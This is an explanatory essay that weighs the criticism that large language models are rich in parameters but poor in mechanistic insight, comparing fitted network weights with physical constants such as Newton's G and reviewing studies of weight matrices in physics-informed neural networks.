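# Why large language models are called rich in parameters but poor in mechanistic insight

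## What does it mean to call a language model rich in parameters and poor in mechanistic insight?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text. By doing this repeatedly, it can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. Their values come from an automatic fitting procedure, not from a theory of language. In physics, by contrast, a theory usually has few parameters and gives much insight. Newton's law of gravity has a single constant, and physicists think it explains a great deal.

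Some physicists criticize AI for having many parameters but giving little mechanistic insight. *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2026) is the clearest recent statement of this criticism. This perspective article in Frontiers in Physics argues an opinion rather than reporting new experiments. Coveney and Highfield write that current AI systems, including language models, can depend on "trillions of meaningless parameters" and "provide no mechanistic insights". A table near the end compares "Pure AI", which learns from data, with their proposed "Big AI", which has physical laws built in. For mechanistic insight, the table lists "None" under pure AI.

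Coveney and Highfield share this concern with a fairly small circle of researchers, including Sauro Succi, who edited their article for the journal. Succi (2025), in *A note on the physical interpretation of neural PDE's*, complained that none of the trillions of parameters in recent chatbots "lends itself to a direct physical interpretation", and asked for "less weights and more insight". Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, ask whether AI is turning science from a search for causes into a search for correlations.

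### Weights, transformers and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic element is the unit, or "neuron", which multiplies each of its inputs by a separate weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. With three inputs, the unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. Weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, and the rest are mostly added constants such as b. A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs. Its number of weights is the number of units times the number of inputs, so two units with three inputs need six weights, while thousands of units with thousands of inputs need millions.

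Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, a network design from 2017. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so the list for "bank" is different after "river" than after "loan". The feed-forward part transforms each list separately, using units like the one above. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a score z for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A token's probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

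Nobody knows in advance which weights would make this work. Developers start with random values and then supply a great deal of data and a simple objective, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes. A language model's objective is to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is 0 for p = 1, about 0.7 for p = 1/2 and about 4.6 for p = 1/100. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the average penalty L. In the simplest version, each weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. Later stages of training use example answers or rewards to adjust the same weights further, but nobody decides at any stage what a particular weight is for.

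Coveney and Highfield's "trillions" is accurate as a parameter count, as the published figures for two 2026 models show. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on April 24 (DeepSeek, 2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168 numbers per token. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of 385 small networks, or "experts", each 3,072 units wide. An expert has three grids of weights, each with 7,168 × 3,072 entries, or about 22 million. Each expert therefore has 66 million weights, and the experts in a single layer have 25.4 billion. Over 61 layers, the experts account for 1.55 trillion of the model's published total of 1.6 trillion parameters. The model uses only seven experts per layer for any one token, so about 49 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek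 trained the model on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so training adjusted the weights at least about 350,000 times. A larger open-weight model from the same year, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### What counts as a mechanism

The word "mechanistic" has a fairly settled meaning in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, which many philosophers now share, of a mechanism as a set of parts that act and interact in an arrangement that produces the behaviour to be explained. One of its examples is the greenhouse effect. Visible and ultraviolet light from the sun passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, which sends energy back mainly as infrared. Gases such as carbon dioxide absorb infrared, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. Someone who knows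 this can work out what more carbon dioxide will do. With only a long record of past temperatures, they could extend the curve but would have no particular reason to expect it to bend when the air changes.

By this standard, a complete printout of a model's weights would not describe its mechanism, because it would not show what the parts do together. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that one could in principle write out a language model as a single giant formula and still be unable to explain why it behaves as it does in a given situation. To find out what the parts do together, researchers have to change one component, hold the others fixed and see what happens to the output, much as biologists knock out a gene. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks in this way.

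This definition does not quite fit the comparison to physics, however. Millière and Buckner distinguish mechanistic explanations from explanations by law, which account for an event by bringing it under a general regularity. Newton's law of gravity is an explanation by law, because it gives the pull between two bodies without naming any parts that produce it. So when Coveney and Highfield use physical law as the standard and call what AI lacks "mechanistic", they must mean something wider, roughly knowledge of how a thing works, whether through its parts or through laws. That seems a fair use of the word, but finding working parts inside a language model is different from finding the law of gravity inside a network, and success in one would not make up for failure in the other.

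### Insight into the model and insight into the subject

A bigger ambiguity is whether insight means understanding the model or the subject it models. A person might want to know how a trained network computes its outputs, or they might want to learn from the network how its subject works, whether that is gravity, language or protein folding.

It is possible to understand a model without learning about the world from it, and the reverse. Anyone can see how to use a printed table of tide times, but the table doesn't explain why there are tides. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating a network as a whole and measuring how its predictions shift as one input changes while the others stay realistic. Done carefully, this gives information about associations in the world, even if nobody can say what any one weight does.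 Learning about causes requires further assumptions. The paper calls the two aims "model audit" and "scientific inference", and criticizes research on interpretable machine learning for repeatedly confusing them. It is also possible to achieve neither. The Transmitter's article *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* describes this situation for scientists who could not understand the brain: "now we can't understand the model of the brain either".

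Coveney and Highfield switch between insight into the subject being modelled and insight into the model itself without saying so. Their complaint is about the subject when they write, after a passage on planetary motion, that "current forms of AI do not provide insights and mechanistic understanding", but it is about the model in the next sentences, where they call the workings of these systems "opaque, even to the system developers". One remedy they mention, AI simple enough for developers to get "more insights into how it works", also concerns the model, while their objection that the weights have no "intrinsic meaning in the real world" concerns the subject. They use "mechanistic interpretability" for a design in which "each parameter maps to physical quantities or processes", a meaning most AI researchers would not recognise. Their table has separate rows for interpretability, where pure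 AI scores "Low", and mechanistic insight, where it scores "None", but the sentence that introduces the table conflates the two again.

It is easy to confuse insight into how a network works with insight into its subject, because one can lead to the other. If a network trained on orbits had learned the law of gravity, people who studied its workings might find the law there. But they would find only shortcuts if that was all the network had learned, however well they understood it. With language models, it is also harder to say what the subject is. A language model learns from text, so its most direct subject is language, and it learns about planets mainly through what people have written about them. Most of Coveney and Highfield's examples come from physics, chemistry and medicine, and conclusions about those fields would not necessarily apply to grammar.

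### The argument, premise by premise

The argument is that a language model predicts without explaining because its individual weights have no meaning outside the model, the weights are fitted rather than derived, and its workings are opaque.

The best supported of these claims is that single weights have no meaning outside the model. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary researcher who uses real data on Portuguese school students. She first fits a straight line: predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (the student's grade in Portuguese minus the average). Both numbers can be interpreted. A student who is average in Portuguese should get about 10.46 in mathematics, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more. She then fits a three-layer network to all the student attributes, and the mean squared error on unseen students drops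 from 16.0 to 8.9 (the network has more information to use, so the improvement is not all due to its form). In the network, a large value for one weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the other weights. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes the same distinction between networks and "local" scientific models, in which most elements stand for something in the phenomenon.

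But a single weight is a very small unit in which to look for meaning. Although Freiesleben and colleagues think analyzing single elements is hopeless, they still hold that the network as a whole represents the phenomenon. Between one weight and the whole network are groups of weights of every size. To test whether such groups have meaning, researchers train networks on problems whose structure is already known and look for that structure in the weights, or they trace groups of units inside working language models.

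Coveney and Highfield support the charge of meaninglessness with what looks like a mistaken argument about number formats. A 32-bit format offers about four billion values, so a model with trillions of parameters must use many values more than once, and they conclude that parameters that share a value "behave identically". But equal weights on different connections have different effects. DeepSeek-V4 works even though it keeps most of its weights in a four-bit format, which has only sixteen bit patterns.

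The premise about fitting is true as a description of training, but it is doubtful how much it proves, since Newton's constant also comes from measurement, as did the 0.77 in the school example. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) sets out conditions under which physicists may read meaning into a fitted weight. The estimate has to be robust and reproducible, and its sign and size have to make physical sense. Even the weights in a plain linear formula can fail to meet these conditions. If two inputs always rise and fall together by the same amount, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 predict exactly as well as weights of 1,000 and −999, and nothing in the data favors either pair. A language model has vastly more room for this kind of ambiguity.

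Coveney and Highfield go further and compare a fitted network to "a glorified 'look up' table". A language model cannot literally be one. DeepSeek-V4 has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, so a table with one row for every possible run of three tokens would need about two quadrillion rows, over a thousand times the number of parameters. This estimate is crude, because most of those runs are gibberish that nobody will ever type. But the model accepts up to a million tokens, so it must be using a more compact method than storing an answer for each input. Experiments with planetary orbits test whether such a method resembles a law. Researchers are also studying whether a few combinations of parameters could account for most of the effect of billions of them, and Coveney is involved in one such effort.

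Opacity comes in several forms. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) review the philosophical literature and report several distinctions, including one between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. DeepSeek's engineers give an example of the first kind. They found two techniques that kept their training runs stable, but they say that why these work "remains an open question".

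Doboszewski and Elder also give reasons not to rely too heavily on this premise. They argue that simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which start from physical equations, are opaque too, meaning that modellers do not fully know why they succeed or fail. If that is right, opacity does not separate machine learning from physics as clearly as Coveney and Highfield's argument requires. It does not always prevent understanding either. Doboszewski and Elder cite cosmologists who learn about the universe from opaque networks by using them alongside simulations whose physical structure they already know. Whether a model counts as opaque depends on the state of research at the time. How far the term still applies to language models depends on what mechanistic interpretability has found inside them, and studies of very small networks can show whether size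 is the cause of the opacity.

Coveney and Highfield conclude that language models predict without explaining, and compare them to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles with which ancient astronomers charted the planets with "dazzling but misleading precision". Their premises don't fully support this conclusion. Even if single weights are meaningless, larger groups of weights might reveal something. People's poor understanding of how the model works also implies nothing about language itself without a further argument. The table's "None" is a much stronger claim than "little so far", since one clear counterexample would refute it. The contrast with Newton also seems to assume, without defense, that a good explanation has to be short. A short explanation worked very well for gravity, but language may have more parts.

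## Why do the few parameters of a physical model explain something?

Under Newton's law of gravity, two bodies attract each other with a force F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is the gravitational constant, about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units. Hansen and Succi use this law as their example of a good theory. They write that once people understand the law's form, G is the only number left to fix by experiment.

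### One law for an apple and the Moon

Force is mass times acceleration, so the falling body's mass cancels out. Anything at a distance r from the Earth's centre therefore accelerates toward it at GM/r², where M is the Earth's mass, about 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg. An apple near the ground is one Earth radius, or 6.37 million metres, from the centre, so its acceleration is 3.98 × 10¹⁴ divided by 4.06 × 10¹³, which is 9.8 m/s².

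The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so r² is 3,600 times larger than at the Earth's surface, and the acceleration should be 9.8/3,600, or about 0.0027 m/s². Astronomers can check this without any theory of gravity. The Moon circles the Earth once every 27.3 days (T) at a distance of about 384,000 km (r). A body moving in such a circle must accelerate toward its centre at 4π²r/T², which is also about 0.0027 m/s².

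G actually does less work here than it seems to. The factor of 3,600 comes from the exponent 2 in the formula, and any other value of G would give the same ratio between the apple and the Moon. If gravity fell off as 1/r, the Moon's acceleration would be 0.16 m/s², sixty times too large. If it fell off as 1/r³, it would be sixty times too small. (Kepler's earlier laws described the orbits of the planets well, but they had no place for an apple.)

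Scientists also can't work out G from the motion of the apple or the Moon alone, because G always appears multiplied by the Earth's mass. Hansen and Succi write that apples, billiard balls and the Moon would all give the same value. For the apple and the Moon, this works only if scientists already know the Earth's mass, which they know because they measured G some other way.

### How G differs from a fitted weight

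The other way is to use bodies small enough to weigh. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how Henry Cavendish did this in 1798. He hung a wooden beam from a thin wire, with a lead ball at each end, and placed two much heavier masses nearby. Their pull turned the beam until the twisted wire pushed back equally hard. The twist gives the force, and the masses and distances are known, so G is the only unknown left in Newton's formula. Once G is known, we can use the apple's fall to solve for the mass of the Earth. Cavendish measured G without using the apple, whereas a weight in a network comes only from the data it helps to fit.

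The formula also gives the results of changes that nobody has made. If the Earth had the same mass but half the radius, an apple dropped near its surface would accelerate downward at 39 m/s². With the Moon's mass and radius, the formula gives 1.62 m/s² at the Moon's surface.

G has units, m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², and these show which quantities it connects. A weight in a language model is a bare number that multiplies other bare numbers. This contrast is real but easy to overstate. *Fundamental constants* (Uzan, 2024) explains that physicists can combine G with the speed of light and Planck's constant to define natural units in which G equals 1. The number then disappears from the equation, which still explains as much as it did before.

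G also seems to have the same value wherever and whenever people measure it. According to *NovaMoon* (2026), a paper on a proposed lunar reference station, laser measurements of the distance to the Moon limit any change in G to less than one part in 10¹⁴ a year. Gallardo, Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope*, tested the exponent on a far larger scale. They estimated how fast clusters of galaxies move toward each other from the faint mark that the clusters' moving gas leaves on the oldest light in the universe. They found that between about 100 million and 750 million light years, gravity falls off as 1/rⁿ with n = 2.1 ± 0.3. They could not test G this way, because the strength of the signal also depends on how much gas the clusters contain.

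Physicists still don't know the gravitational constant, G, very precisely. A NIST team spent ten years repeating a French experiment, once with copper masses and once with sapphire ones. In April 2026 it published a value of 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹, 0.0235% below the French result. Undetected errors may explain part of the gap. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, examined the sixteen measurements behind the official value and found that their stated errors would have to be about 3.5 times larger to account for the disagreement among them. The committee that sets the official value multiplies the stated errors by 3.9.

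Newton's law of gravitation is one of the most explanatory laws in physics, yet its constant, G, is the least precisely known of the fundamental constants. An error of one part in ten thousand in G would not change our understanding of why the Moon stays in orbit, but an error in the exponent on distance would.

### The elephant

A small number of parameters does not guarantee an explanation. Dyson (2004) recalled in Nature that in the spring of 1953 he showed Enrico Fermi his students' and his own calculations of how mesons, a kind of short-lived particle, scatter off protons. The results agreed pretty well with Fermi's measurements. When Dyson asked whether the agreement impressed him, Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters had gone into the calculation. Dyson said four. Fermi replied that according to his friend John von Neumann, four parameters were enough to "fit an elephant", and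 a fifth would make it wiggle its trunk.

Hansen and Succi tell this story too, but in their version Dyson answers "Five". This is almost certainly a slip, because Dyson also gave the number as four in a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Fermi's rejection of our work*, but it doesn't change the story's moral.

Before Fermi asked for the number of parameters, which people usually take to be the point of the story, he had already made a different objection. He told Dyson that a good calculation needs either a clear physical picture or a self-consistent mathematical formalism, and that Dyson had neither. The calculation did not converge, so Dyson's team had cut it off at arbitrary points, which introduced the four parameters. Fermi was right about the theory. Mesons and protons consist of quarks, which nobody had thought of in 1953, and Dyson said in the interview that any agreement with experiment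 had been "illusory".

Taking von Neumann literally shows that parameters are hard to count. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (Jin and Yuan, 2024) reviews several attempts to draw an elephant. The first used a Fourier series, which is a sum of waves, and needed more than 20 parameters for a reasonable likeness. A later drawing used four complex numbers, each of which is a pair of ordinary numbers, and counting the parameters set to zero would have brought the total to 20. *How to fit any dataset with a single parameter* (telescoper, 2021) points to a formula by Laurent Boué that needs only one parameter.

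*Least square fitting with one parameter less* (2015) fits a formula with four parameters to data from lattices of different sizes. One starting guess led to a solution in which the first parameter was about −1.6. Another led, by accident, to a solution in which it was −4.4. Both curves fit the data well, but they quickly diverge for lattices larger than those in the data. Although this parameter has a physical meaning, the data were not enough to determine its value. A separate measurement, like Cavendish's of G, might have determined it.

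Physicists can use statistical scores to guard against models with too many parameters. One common score adds a penalty for each free parameter, equal to the natural logarithm of the number of measurements, and a lower score is better. Kumar used it to compare descriptions of the scatter in the sixteen values of G, where the penalty was ln 16, or 2.77, per parameter. When a third parameter was added to the best description, its best value was effectively zero, so the fit did not improve and the score rose by 2.77.

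*Models, Large Language and Otherwise*, a post on the particle physicist's blog 4gravitons, uses such tests to compare physics with language models. According to the post, people in particle physics take the model with the best score to be roughly how the world works. But a neural network can beat simplified chemical models at predicting how a protein folds, even though proteins don't fold by running a neural network. A good score is therefore evidence that a model has captured something, but not necessarily the mechanism.

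### Nineteen numbers that nobody can explain

The Standard Model, the best theory in physics, has 19 free parameters, which is too many by von Neumann's standard. It describes all known elementary particles and every force except gravity. *Analytical methods in Quantum Field Theories* (2026) lists the parameters. Nine are masses, for the six quarks, the electron and its two heavier relatives. Three set the strengths of the forces, four describe how quarks turn into one another, two belong to the Higgs field, and the last is an angle in the theory of the strong force. Physicists put all of them in by hand, "with no deeper explanation". Neutrinos also have mass, and Uzan counts at least seven more constants to account for it.

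Uzan defines the fundamental constants of a theory as the smallest set of parameters that the theory cannot explain. He adds that the list reflects physicists' ignorance even more than their knowledge. The values in his table look arbitrary. The number that fixes the electron's mass is about 0.000003, while the corresponding number for the top quark is about 1, and nobody knows why they differ by a factor of more than 300,000. Quigg (2025), in *Perspectives and Questions*, admits that physicists also do not know what, if anything, determines which particles and forces the theory contains.

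A physical parameter can explain a great deal even if its own value is unexplained. Quigg points out that the electron's mass governs the size of atoms. In hydrogen, the typical distance between the electron and the nucleus is inversely proportional to that mass, so if electrons were twice as heavy, hydrogen atoms would be about half as wide, and chemistry would change too. An engineer can double a single weight in a language model and see what the program prints, but nobody would learn from this how English would be different.

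The parameters of the Standard Model are unexplained inputs too, so that cannot be the complaint about language models. The difference is that each of the Standard Model's 19 parameters has a fixed place in equations about particles, and the same value has to work in every experiment.

### Data divided by parameters

Hansen and Succi try to express the contrast between physics and AI as a single ratio. They define a model's "fitting efficiency" as f = D/P, where D is the number of data and P is the number of parameters required for a satisfactory fit. Scientists aim for a large f, and a perfect theory with no free parameters would have an infinite f. Machine learning, they write, "and most notably LLM's", works at the opposite end, with f far below 1. A model with more parameters than data risks overfitting, which means it matches the examples it has seen, including their noise, but fails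 on new ones.

This is wrong for language models if each training token counts as one datum. Dividing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens by its 1.6 trillion parameters gives an f of about 21. Even OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens, for an f of 1.7. Hansen and Succi are impressed that language models avoid overfitting, but on these figures the risk of overfitting is lower than they suppose.

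The value of f depends on what counts as one piece of data. If D counts whole documents, f for DeepSeek's model drops below 1 once the average document is longer than 21 tokens, and at an assumed thousand tokens per document it is about 0.02. One reason to count documents is that the words within each are related, and a statistician would not treat fifty blood tests from one patient as fifty patients. But the training procedure scores the model on every token separately, and a long document contains more to learn from than a short one.

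Much of the text on the internet is also repetitive, but repetition would bring f below 1 only if fewer than one token in twenty were new.

One could instead measure both the weights and the text in bits. If all of DeepSeek's weights took four bits each, as most of them do, the model would hold about 6.4 trillion bits. For f to fall below 1, the text would have to supply less than 0.2 bits per token, which would mean that a reader could typically predict the next token with nearly 90% confidence. Ordinary text is less predictable than that, so this rough estimate agrees with the token count. Hansen and Succi's claim therefore holds if the data are counted in documents, but probably not if they are counted in any smaller unit. The claim fits other kinds of network better. For example, an image classifier with ten million weights and 50,000 labelled pictures has an f of 0.005.

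Another difficulty is that f does not measure insight, however one counts. Kumar's archive has sixteen measurements of one constant, so f is 16, which is lower than DeepSeek's 21. Adding centuries of planetary observations would raise f for Newton's law into the millions, but the law would explain no more than before. P is also hard to determine, because the definition counts only the parameters that a good fit requires, and large models, including many in physics, often depend mainly on a few combinations of their parameters. Capturing a lot of data with very few numbers is impressive, as Hansen and Succi say, but Dyson's four-parameter theory did this reasonably well, and it described particles that do not exist in the form he assumed.

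### Physics with many fitted constants

Most of what physicists do also involves models with more than one constant, which the comparison between one constant and a trillion leaves out. Chemists who simulate proteins use a "force field", a formula for the energy of a molecule. It treats each chemical bond as a spring, with one constant for its stiffness and another for its natural length, and has further terms for bond angles, twists and electric charges. Every type of bond needs its own constants, so a force field can have hundreds or thousands. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are often tens of kilometres wide, too large to represent individual clouds. Modellers therefore add simplified formulas for clouds, called parameterisations, with constants such as the rate at which rising air mixes with the air around it. They tune some of these constants until the model matches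 observations.

Particle physicists use a program called Geant4 to simulate how particles pass through matter. *GEANT4 Parameter Tuning Using Professor* (2019) reports an attempt to improve the program by fitting its parameters to experiments. The paper concludes that good agreement with many datasets would require more parameters, and that one natural step would be to allow different values for different target nuclei. The gravitational constant G, by contrast, has the same value for copper and sapphire.

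Such constants fall somewhere between G and a network's weight. The stiffness of a bond has a meaning outside the model, since chemists can also estimate it from the infrared light that the molecule absorbs. But the fitted value may partly make up for an error in another term, and it may not carry over to a different molecule. Uzan cites the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar contrast between the viscosity of water, which people measure because calculating it is too complicated, and a fundamental constant, which can't be calculated from anything deeper that anyone knows of.

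Force fields and climate models explain things despite their many constants because much of their content is in equations that nobody fitted to data. A climate model conserves energy whatever value its modellers choose for the mixing of air in clouds. Nearly all the content of Newton's law of gravity is in its form, which makes gravity depend only on mass and distance and makes the pull drop to a quarter when the distance doubles. The constant G only sets the overall strength.

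A transformer also has equations, but developers use nearly the same ones for English, Chinese and computer code, and with modest changes for images and proteins. Equations that fit so many subjects carry little information about any one of them, just as we learn nothing about elephants from the fact that a Fourier series can draw one. Anything we can learn about language from a language model must therefore be mostly in the values of its weights.

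## Can the structure of a problem be read from a network's weights?

Tucny, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on a well-understood equation for moving fluids to see whether its weights would reflect the physics it had learned. The network solved the equation, but its weights looked almost random. Succi co-wrote the paper, *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)*, which first circulated as *Two ways to knowledge?*.

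### A fluid equation and its banded matrix

The Burgers equation is a simplified model of a fluid that moves along a line:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the fluid's velocity at position x and time t, and ν is its viscosity. Because of the term u ∂u/∂x, fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it, and the velocity curve gets steeper. Viscosity smooths the curve out. Tucny and colleagues started with the velocity u = sin(2πx) on a line from 0 to 1, so the fluid in both halves moves toward the middle. At about t = 0.16 a shock forms there, where the velocity drops almost vertically. The viscosity was 0.01/π, or about 0.003, which is low enough to keep the shock thin.

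A conventional solver divides the line into points and moves forward in small time steps. The new velocity at each point depends only on the old velocities at that point and its nearest neighbours. The pattern is easiest to see in a simpler equation, for something that drifts at a constant speed and spreads out as it goes. If U stands for the drift in one step and D for the spreading, the rule is:

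new uᵢ = (D + U/2) uᵢ₋₁ + (1 − 2D) uᵢ + (D − U/2) uᵢ₊₁

With D = 0.1 and U = 0, each point keeps 80% of its value and takes 10% of each neighbour's. For 100 points, this rule is a matrix of 100 × 100 numbers. Only 298 of the 10,000 entries are nonzero, all on the main diagonal or right next to it. A reader can see from this banded matrix that influence passes only between neighbours, and can work out D and U from the entries.

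Tucny and colleagues used a different kind of solver, a physics-informed neural network, which is trained with a penalty for violating a known equation. Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi (2026) explain the method in *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems*. For a chosen position and time, the software computes the network's output u and how fast u changes with each. It substitutes these values into the Burgers equation, and any difference between the two sides adds to the penalty. Errors in the starting velocities and at the two ends of the line also add to it. Training lowers the total. Because the developers supply the equation, finding it in the weights would not be a discovery, but it might still be visible there.

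The network had about 71,000 parameters, in eight hidden layers of 100 units each and an output layer. Its hidden units used tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It predicted the shock well. Ganguly and colleagues later trained the same design ten times from different random starts, and the average error in the velocity at t = 0.3 was about 0.002 every time.

### Weights that look random

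Succi had proposed treating a network's layers as time steps and its units as grid points. On that view, a network that has learned a fluid equation might contain banded matrices. Tucny and colleagues found dense ones instead, with weights spread symmetrically around zero.

They then compared the matrices with random ones. A matrix's eigenvalues describe how it stretches and rotates the lists of numbers it multiplies. The eigenvalues of a large matrix of independent random numbers fill a disc when plotted in a plane. The eigenvalues of the trained matrices filled a disc too, and in the first version of the paper the radii varied by less than 3%.

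Another comparison used singular values. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern, scaled by a number called a singular value. For a large random matrix, these values follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has a sharp upper edge. Most of the singular values in the Burgers network fit the curve, but a few of the largest did not. Tucny and colleagues think these may reflect a slight bias toward certain directions, acquired in training.

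They also describe the weights as roughly Gaussian, or bell-shaped, and take this as a sign that the network spreads information over all its weights. Their figures fit this description badly. Kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to a distribution, is 3 for a bell curve and 1.8 for a flat one. The first version of the paper gave values of about 2 to 2.3, and the revised version lists 2.14, 2.94 and 1.97 for an early, a middle and a late layer. Training began from a flat distribution, so many of the weights may not have moved far from their starting values.

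The network failed on a harder problem, with no viscosity and a sudden jump in the starting velocity. Its weights looked less random in this case, with a kurtosis of 6.47 in the middle layer. Tucny and colleagues suggest that well-trained networks tend to have random weights, but one success and one failure are thin evidence for this, and language models seem to show the opposite pattern.

In *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) had earlier reached a similar result with a harder equation, the Boltzmann equation, which describes how the molecules of a gas travel and collide. They examined a network that predicts how a thin gas flows past rows of cylinders. The network took in two coordinates and a number for how thin the gas was, and returned the velocity, pressure and stresses. It had nine hidden layers of 100 units, and its training combined simulated data with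 penalties for violating two laws of fluid motion. The weights in the first and last hidden layers formed bell curves around zero, with no visible trace of the physics. The researchers argue that looking deeper is unlikely to help, because multiplying random-looking matrices gives another random-looking matrix.

### The hidden units are not grid points

It was probably a mistake to expect a banded matrix. As Ganguly and colleagues make explicit, the Burgers network takes in one position and one time and returns one velocity. Given x = 0.6 and t = 0.3, it computes the velocity there without receiving the velocities at neighbouring points. A hidden unit therefore does not stand for a place on the line, and there is no more reason to expect a connection between units 41 and 42 than between units 41 and 90. The layers are not time steps either, because time is one of the inputs. The network uses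 all eight hidden layers whether t is 0.01 or 0.3.

A fairer test would use a network that takes the velocities at 100 points and returns the velocities at the same points one step later. For the drift-and-spread equation, a single layer without tanh would be enough. If it learned to give the right answer for every input, its weights would have to form the banded matrix, because no other matrix gives the same answers.

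Tucny, Durve and Succi acknowledged part of this problem, which is that their comparison assumes an ordering that hidden units generally lack. They thought this mattered less in their case because the inputs were spatial coordinates. But the coordinates enter the network as two numbers, so they don't put the hidden units in any order.

In the revised Burgers paper, Tucny and colleagues also built a banded network by hand, with 15 layers of eight units and D = U = 1. Signals passing through it broke into a checkerboard of growing and shrinking values, as they do in a conventional solver when D is too large. So a network can be built to imitate a grid solver, but this example doesn't show whether training would produce one.

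### Reordering the units

Two networks can compute the same thing even when their weight matrices look completely different. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, exchanges two rows of one matrix and two columns of the next but doesn't change the network's outputs. There are 100! ways to order 100 units, or about 10¹⁵⁸, and each hidden layer can be reordered separately.

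This makes the disc of eigenvalues hard to interpret, because eigenvalues change when the rows are reordered. The simplest example is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All its eigenvalues equal 1, but shuffling its rows spreads them around a circle. Its singular values stay the same, so they are better to measure.

Reordering also undermines some comparisons between runs. Ganguly and colleagues compared the hidden-layer weights of two of their networks entry by entry, on a scale where 1 means identical apart from overall size and 0 means unrelated. Every score was within about 0.02 of zero. They conclude that many unrelated sets of weights can produce the same solution. That may well be true, but two copies of a single network would also score near zero if someone shuffled the units in one copy. A fair comparison would first need to match up the units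 that do the same job. In a smaller network for another equation, they found that the most active units differed from run to run, and inferred that no unit has a role tied to the problem. But the same roles could have been present in every run, in units with different numbers.

Even a shuffled banded matrix has 9,702 zeros, which would show up as a huge spike at zero in a histogram of the weights. There was no such spike, so these networks did not learn a neighbour-to-neighbour rule in any order.

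### Learned patterns in random weights

Training begins from random weights, so a trained matrix may combine leftover randomness with something learned. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) writes the matrix as W = R + S, where R is random and S is a learned pattern with only a few directions. This split is a modelling device, and the paper does not claim that real networks divide so neatly.

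Such a pattern would be easy to miss in a histogram of weights, which was the main evidence in the Boltzmann study. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix of random numbers with a typical size of 0.1 has a largest singular value of about 2. Adding a pattern with a single direction and a singular value of 5, spread evenly over the matrix, changes each entry by only about 0.05. The histogram gets 12% wider, which nobody would notice, but the largest singular value rises from 2 to about 5.2. In the Burgers network, one would look for such a pattern in the few large singular values, but neither paper reports what those directions do.

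The random part of the weights may matter as well. In an appendix to *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow compare two image classifiers. One was fully trained and reached 53.5% accuracy. The other kept its first two layers at their random starting values while the later layers learned, and it reached 46%. When they removed directions that made up 80% of the sum of the singular values in the first two layers, the fully trained network still reached 50%, but the other fell to chance. Its later layers had apparently adapted to those particular random values. This is a problem for the argument that multiplying random-looking matrices can only give more randomness, because that argument depends on the matrices being independent of each other.

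Tucny and colleagues concede that no general conclusions follow from two examples and that the weights may be the wrong quantity to inspect. They also accept that a deeper analysis might extract some meaning, but call that route "indirect, opaque and laborious". Their results support the claim that people can't see a physical law by looking at the weights of these networks, but don't show that the networks contain no trace of it.

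### What training changes in a language model

Several groups have measured how far training moves a language model's weights from the Marchenko–Pastur curve. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score from the singular values of a model's final weight matrix. In its simplest form, the score depends on how unequal the squares of those values are. It predicted test accuracy in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5, and in image networks. That is impressive for a score calculated without any training or test data, but for the same reason it can't show what a model has learned. For example, a model trained on English and one trained on Chinese could have the same score.

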